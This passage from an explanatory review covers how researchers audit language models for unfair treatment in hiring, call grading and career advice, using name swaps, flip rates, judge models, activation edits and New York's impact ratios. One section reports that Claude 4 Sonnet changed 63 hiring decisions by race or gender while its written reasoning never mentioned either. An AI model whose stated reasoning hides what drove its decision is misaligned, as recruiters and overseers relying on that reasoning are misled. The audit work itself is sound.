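GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, did better when it judged the same Qwen3-4B predictions. The 399 it flagged had an average IU of 4.42, compared with 2.35 for the rest. But the flagged predictions accounted for only about 17% of the total IU, so a developer who reviewed them alone would miss most of the unfairness.

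The researchers also asked each model to name the five words that had most influenced its answer, and checked whether a racial term was among them. For Qwen3-4B, this worked better than the direct question. Predictions with a racial term on the list had an average IU of 3.55, and the others 1.49. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 3.33 and 1.65. Like the reasons models gave for their HateCheck verdicts, these lists may not match how the model reached its decision.

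Gradients separated the predictions far more sharply than the judges did. Wang and colleagues flagged the half of the predictions with the largest gradients for racial terms, and that half had an average IU of 5.02, compared with 0.09 for the other half. Both judges are models from 2025, and stronger ones may do better. Even so, a developer can check whether the racial term changed a prediction by replacing the term and running the classifier again. A judge's opinion would be more useful for deciding whether two comments deserve the same treatment, which can't be determined by rerunning the classifier. This experiment did not test that use.

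## Audits of language models that make decisions about people

When a language model screens job applicants or grades employees, the identity term usually describes the person the decision affects. The usual test adapts the correspondence audit, the method Bertrand and Mullainathan used when they sent employers fictitious résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that applications with Black-sounding names in that study had a callback rate of about 6.5%, and that white-sounding names raised the rate by 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

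Field researchers usually compare averages over many applications, because an employer might notice the same application arriving twice under different names. An auditor can give a language model both versions, and so can also count how often the decision changes when only the name does.

### The same résumé under two names

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented 24,024 pairs of candidates. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered only "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a telephone interview.

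Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets a callback, $c$ the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and $n$ the number of all pairs. Then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n}$$

The flip rate can never be smaller than the size of the gap, but it can be much larger. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Only White name gets callback | Only Black name gets callback | Gap (points) | Flip rate |
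|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations and suggest that newer training methods caused it. The reversal is less certain than the later pattern because the earlier generation consists of a single model.

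GPT-5.4-mini made different decisions in 1,775 pairs, although it looks neutral judged by the gap alone. About one in six of its rejections went to a candidate whose counterpart was not rejected. Gemma-4-31B has a clearer gap but less than a third as many flips. Across all 14 models, the rank correlation between the flip rate and the size of the gap is −0.02, so neither predicts the other.

In toxicity detection, such disagreement can come from differences in context. Here the context is identical within each pair, so the flips must largely cancel out. It is unclear how many of the flips are related to race, because hosted models can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. Gao and colleagues used that setting and treated the answers as deterministic, but they did not repeat any requests.

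In 48,048 pairs that differed in gender but not race, GPT-5.4-mini's flip rate was 7.1%, close to its 7.4% for race. Qwen3.5's rate was 5.6% in both tests, and Gemma-4's was 2.3% in both. The two rates are within 1.5 points of each other for 12 of the 13 models that took both tests. Random variation or reactions to particular names would produce this pattern, while separate effects of race and gender would produce it only if they were about the same size in nearly every model. Many of the flips are therefore probably arbitrary and not specific to race or gender. Swapping names associated with the same race and gender would show how many.

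The exception is GPT-oss-120b, with flip rates of 11.7% for race and 7.7% for gender. It also gave callbacks to 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test. The prompt was the same in both tests, so some other part of the set-up may have changed.

### Averages over different résumés

Some audits show each résumé to the model only once, under a single name. For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated about 361,000 applications for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each applicant's education, experience and skills at random from realistic distributions, added a random name, and asked GPT-3.5 for a score from 0 to 100. This design gives an average score for each group, but it can't measure individual unfairness because each applicant was scored under only one name.

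Women scored 0.45 points higher than men on average, and Black applicants scored 0.07 points lower than white applicants. The racial gap is small because it averages two larger gaps in opposite directions. Black women scored 0.16 points above white women, while Black men scored 0.30 points below white men.

More increases and decreases may cancel out among individual applicants. GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five, so it is unlikely to have raised every woman's score by 0.45. The average would be the same if being a woman raised 9% of scores by five points and left the rest unchanged, or if it raised 30% by five points and lowered 21% by five. The published averages are not enough to tell these cases apart.

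Even a small average difference in scores can matter when there is a cutoff. If an employer accepted everyone with a score of at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with similar white men, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass, white women 1.4 points more likely, and Black women 1.7 points more likely.

An and colleagues' results for women conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points. The model gave a score in one study and a yes-or-no decision in the other, and the résumés also differed. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites another disagreement, between two résumé studies of the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive gender and racial bias, and the other found neither.

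Studies of other models also disagree, mainly about Black men. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports a simulation in which some systems discriminated significantly, especially against Black men. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, An and colleagues summarize their later study of several leading models, which again found an advantage for women and a disadvantage for Black men. An employer therefore can't assume that a bias found with one prompt and set of résumés will have the same direction in its own system.

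### Adding an employer's details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that changing the prompt can create a gap between demographic groups in a model that had seemed neutral. They began with two simple tests from earlier work. One followed a 2023 design by Tamkin and colleagues, in which a language model writes short scenarios about decisions such as hiring or lending, and the evaluator varies the person's race and gender. The other used real résumés with different names. In both, instructions not to discriminate nearly eliminated the gaps.

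Karvonen and Marks kept those instructions but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. These commercial models' gaps disappeared when they were told to reason before deciding, but returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

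Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but removing it made little difference.

The main results are group averages. Since the same résumés carried both kinds of name, a gap of 11 points means that the decision changed for at least 11% of them. The audit also includes some individual cases. In a test where Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rates differed by 10 to 11 points, it changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's race or gender. Its written reasoning never mentioned either, so a recruiter who read it would have found no sign of the bias that comparing the two decisions reveals. Karvonen and Marks do not report how many of the 63 changes went in each direction, so the changes can't be compared with the gap in detail.

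They then tried to remove the bias inside the model. At each layer, a network represents a text as lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these for texts about each of two groups and used the difference to find a direction $u$ that tracks race or gender. While the model ran, they replaced each activation $v$ with

$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - m\big)\,u$$

where $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along that direction and $m$ is the midpoint between the two groups. Every text then has the same neutral position along $u$, and the rest of the activation stays the same.

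The edit reduced the gaps in four open models to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. A small gap after the edit does not prove that individual decisions stopped changing, because changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

The edit also worked for a signal of race that a list of names would miss. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network to anonymous résumés. Some named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit reduced that gap even though the researchers had derived it from other texts. College names can also signal other things, such as prestige, but the gap shrank after an edit aimed at race, which suggests that race was part of the reason.

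### Grading employees' calls

Employers also use language models to evaluate their staff. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* covers 18 models and 3,000 transcripts of real customer service calls. The models answered questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?", gave a confidence score from 0 to 100, and wrote feedback for the employee. The researchers changed the employee's apparent identity and, in separate tests, the style of the employee's language.

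They report the flip rate together with the mean absolute change in score, which is a swap gap averaged over all pairs of groups.

| Change to the transcript | Flip rate | Mean change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (name and pronouns) | 6.8% | 4.1 |
| Ethnicity (name only) | 6.0% | 4.7 |
| Ethnicity (name and typical phrases) | 9.7% | 10.3 |
| Politeness | 6.9% | 5.3 |
| Formality | 7.1% | 4.6 |

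A name alone had less effect on both measures than a name with phrases such as "Gracias". The results for religion were similar, with a flip rate of 6.3% for names alone and 9.2% when the employee also used expressions such as "Inshallah". Which model is worst depends on the measure. Llama-3.2-3B had the highest flip rate, at 13.0% compared with 10.2% for Amazon's Nova Micro, but its confidence scores moved less, by an average of 5.3 points compared with 8.0.

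When the researchers repeated requests without any change, 3.8% of the answers differed on average. They conclude that the higher rates reflect systematic unfairness. That conclusion is too strong for names and pronouns, because making the employee more polite or formal changed the answers just as often, so the models may simply be sensitive to edits. The evidence is better for the added phrases, which had a larger effect than the changes in style.

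Neither measure shows whether a score rose or fell, so these results do not show whether the models consistently marked down one ethnic group. The averages in An and colleagues' study show which groups gained, but not how many individual scores changed. An employee who suspects discrimination would need both kinds of result.

Accuracy can't replace either measure. Four models that agreed with human graders on 79% to 83% of answers had flip rates from 6.3% to 10.9%.

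### Equal access to advice, but a different tone

A model can also treat people differently without making a decision about them. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B 30 questions about careers. They asked each question as eight different people, who varied in age, gender and whether they were born in the United States or had immigrated. Neither model refused any request, so a test based on refusals would find no unfairness.

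The researchers then counted hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps", and used software to rate how positive each answer sounded. GPT-4 hedged most with younger men. Its answers sounded less positive than Llama's for some identities and more positive for others, with no pattern common to both models.

The differences in hedging are small. The paper describes its figures as rates per 100 words, but each is a whole number divided by 30, which suggests they are average counts over the 30 answers. If so, GPT-4 used 12 hedging words in its answers to older US-born women and 22 in its answers to younger US-born men, a difference of one word per three answers.

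The statistical evidence is also weak. Eight identities form 28 pairs, so two models and two measures give 112 comparisons. Chance alone would produce five or six results significant at the 5% level. The paper lists the eight largest differences, three of which are significant at that level. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests, and they call the results exploratory.

These are signed averages over matched answers. The study doesn't report the mean absolute difference for individual questions, and because it used only one answer per question and identity, it can't separate an effect on a particular question from random variation. A larger study with the same design and repeated answers could test whether some people consistently get less confident advice.

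### What New York City's hiring law measures

Local Law 144 has required employers in New York City to obtain bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The audits compare groups of applicants by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, normally using data from real applicants. An independent auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead calculates the scoring rate, the share of the group's applicants who score above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio.

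The combinations would matter in a case like the one An and colleagues reported, where Black women and Black men had opposite results. But the calculation doesn't require the auditor to change an applicant's name and run the tool again.

An impact ratio can make a difference look small when a tool accepts nearly everyone. GPT-3.5-turbo gave callbacks to 91% of the candidates in Gao and colleagues' test, so its 2.12-point gap gives a ratio of about 0.98. But the model rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than White-named ones. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, where most applications got no callback, a 3.2-point gap gives a ratio of about 0.67.

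All 14 models in Gao and colleagues' race test have ratios of at least 0.93, well above the 0.80 rule of thumb, though the law does not set a minimum ratio. This is true even of Llama-3.1-8B, whose decisions changed in 15% of pairs. In the gender test, only Claude 3 Haiku falls below 0.80, with a ratio of about 0.79 in favour of women.

These ratios come from invented candidates with identical qualifications, whereas real applicants have different records. Suppose a tool advances 30% of an employer's white applicants and 21% of its Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.70, which an auditor would report as a large disparity. If the employer swaps the names on every application and no decision changes, the whole disparity comes from the rest of the application, such as previous jobs or education. The employer would still have to find out whether those criteria predict good work.

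In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. A name swap could test whether the software reacts to a name that signals race or gender, but not whether real applicants who were Black, female or older had advanced at lower rates.

### From an audit to a system in use

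An audit that changes only the name on an application gives strong evidence about how the name affects the decision. Its results apply to the model version, prompt and applications that the auditor used. Gao and colleagues gave each model the job title, company, location and date, but no job description. Karvonen and Marks also omitted detailed job descriptions, and acknowledge that their tests did not cover a whole hiring process. A company that uses the same model may add its own criteria, combine the score with other information, or have a recruiter review the result.

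The format of the decision can matter more than the applicant's identity. In *Fragile preferences*, three models chose between two candidates at a time. When one candidate was a man and the other a woman, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time and the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. An auditor who always listed the woman in that position would mistake an order effect for a strong preference for women. Auditors therefore have to present each pair in both orders.

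Auditors also have to choose what to compare a name with. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés that had a name with the same résumés without one. One version of Gemini rated an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a Black, Hispanic or White name than when it had none. A version of Claude rated two stronger résumés higher with a name from any of the three groups. This comparison measures the effect of having a name at all, which can be large even if the model treats the three groups alike.

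Names are an imperfect signal of group membership. Correspondence audits use distinctive names to make the signal clear, but many applicants' names reveal little about their race. Their address, college or previous employer may reveal more, and a name swap leaves these unchanged.

Hartmann and colleagues' audit of commercial moderation services was closer to real use because they tested products that websites can buy. They found the mismatch in Google's service by measuring both score differences within pairs and error rates for groups.

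An outside auditor can often use a public interface to test how a model responds when only the identity terms change, but rarely has the records of real applicants. An employer that keeps its applications can calculate the selection rates that New York requires, then rerun the same applications under other names. As controls, it can rerun applications unchanged and swap names within the same group.
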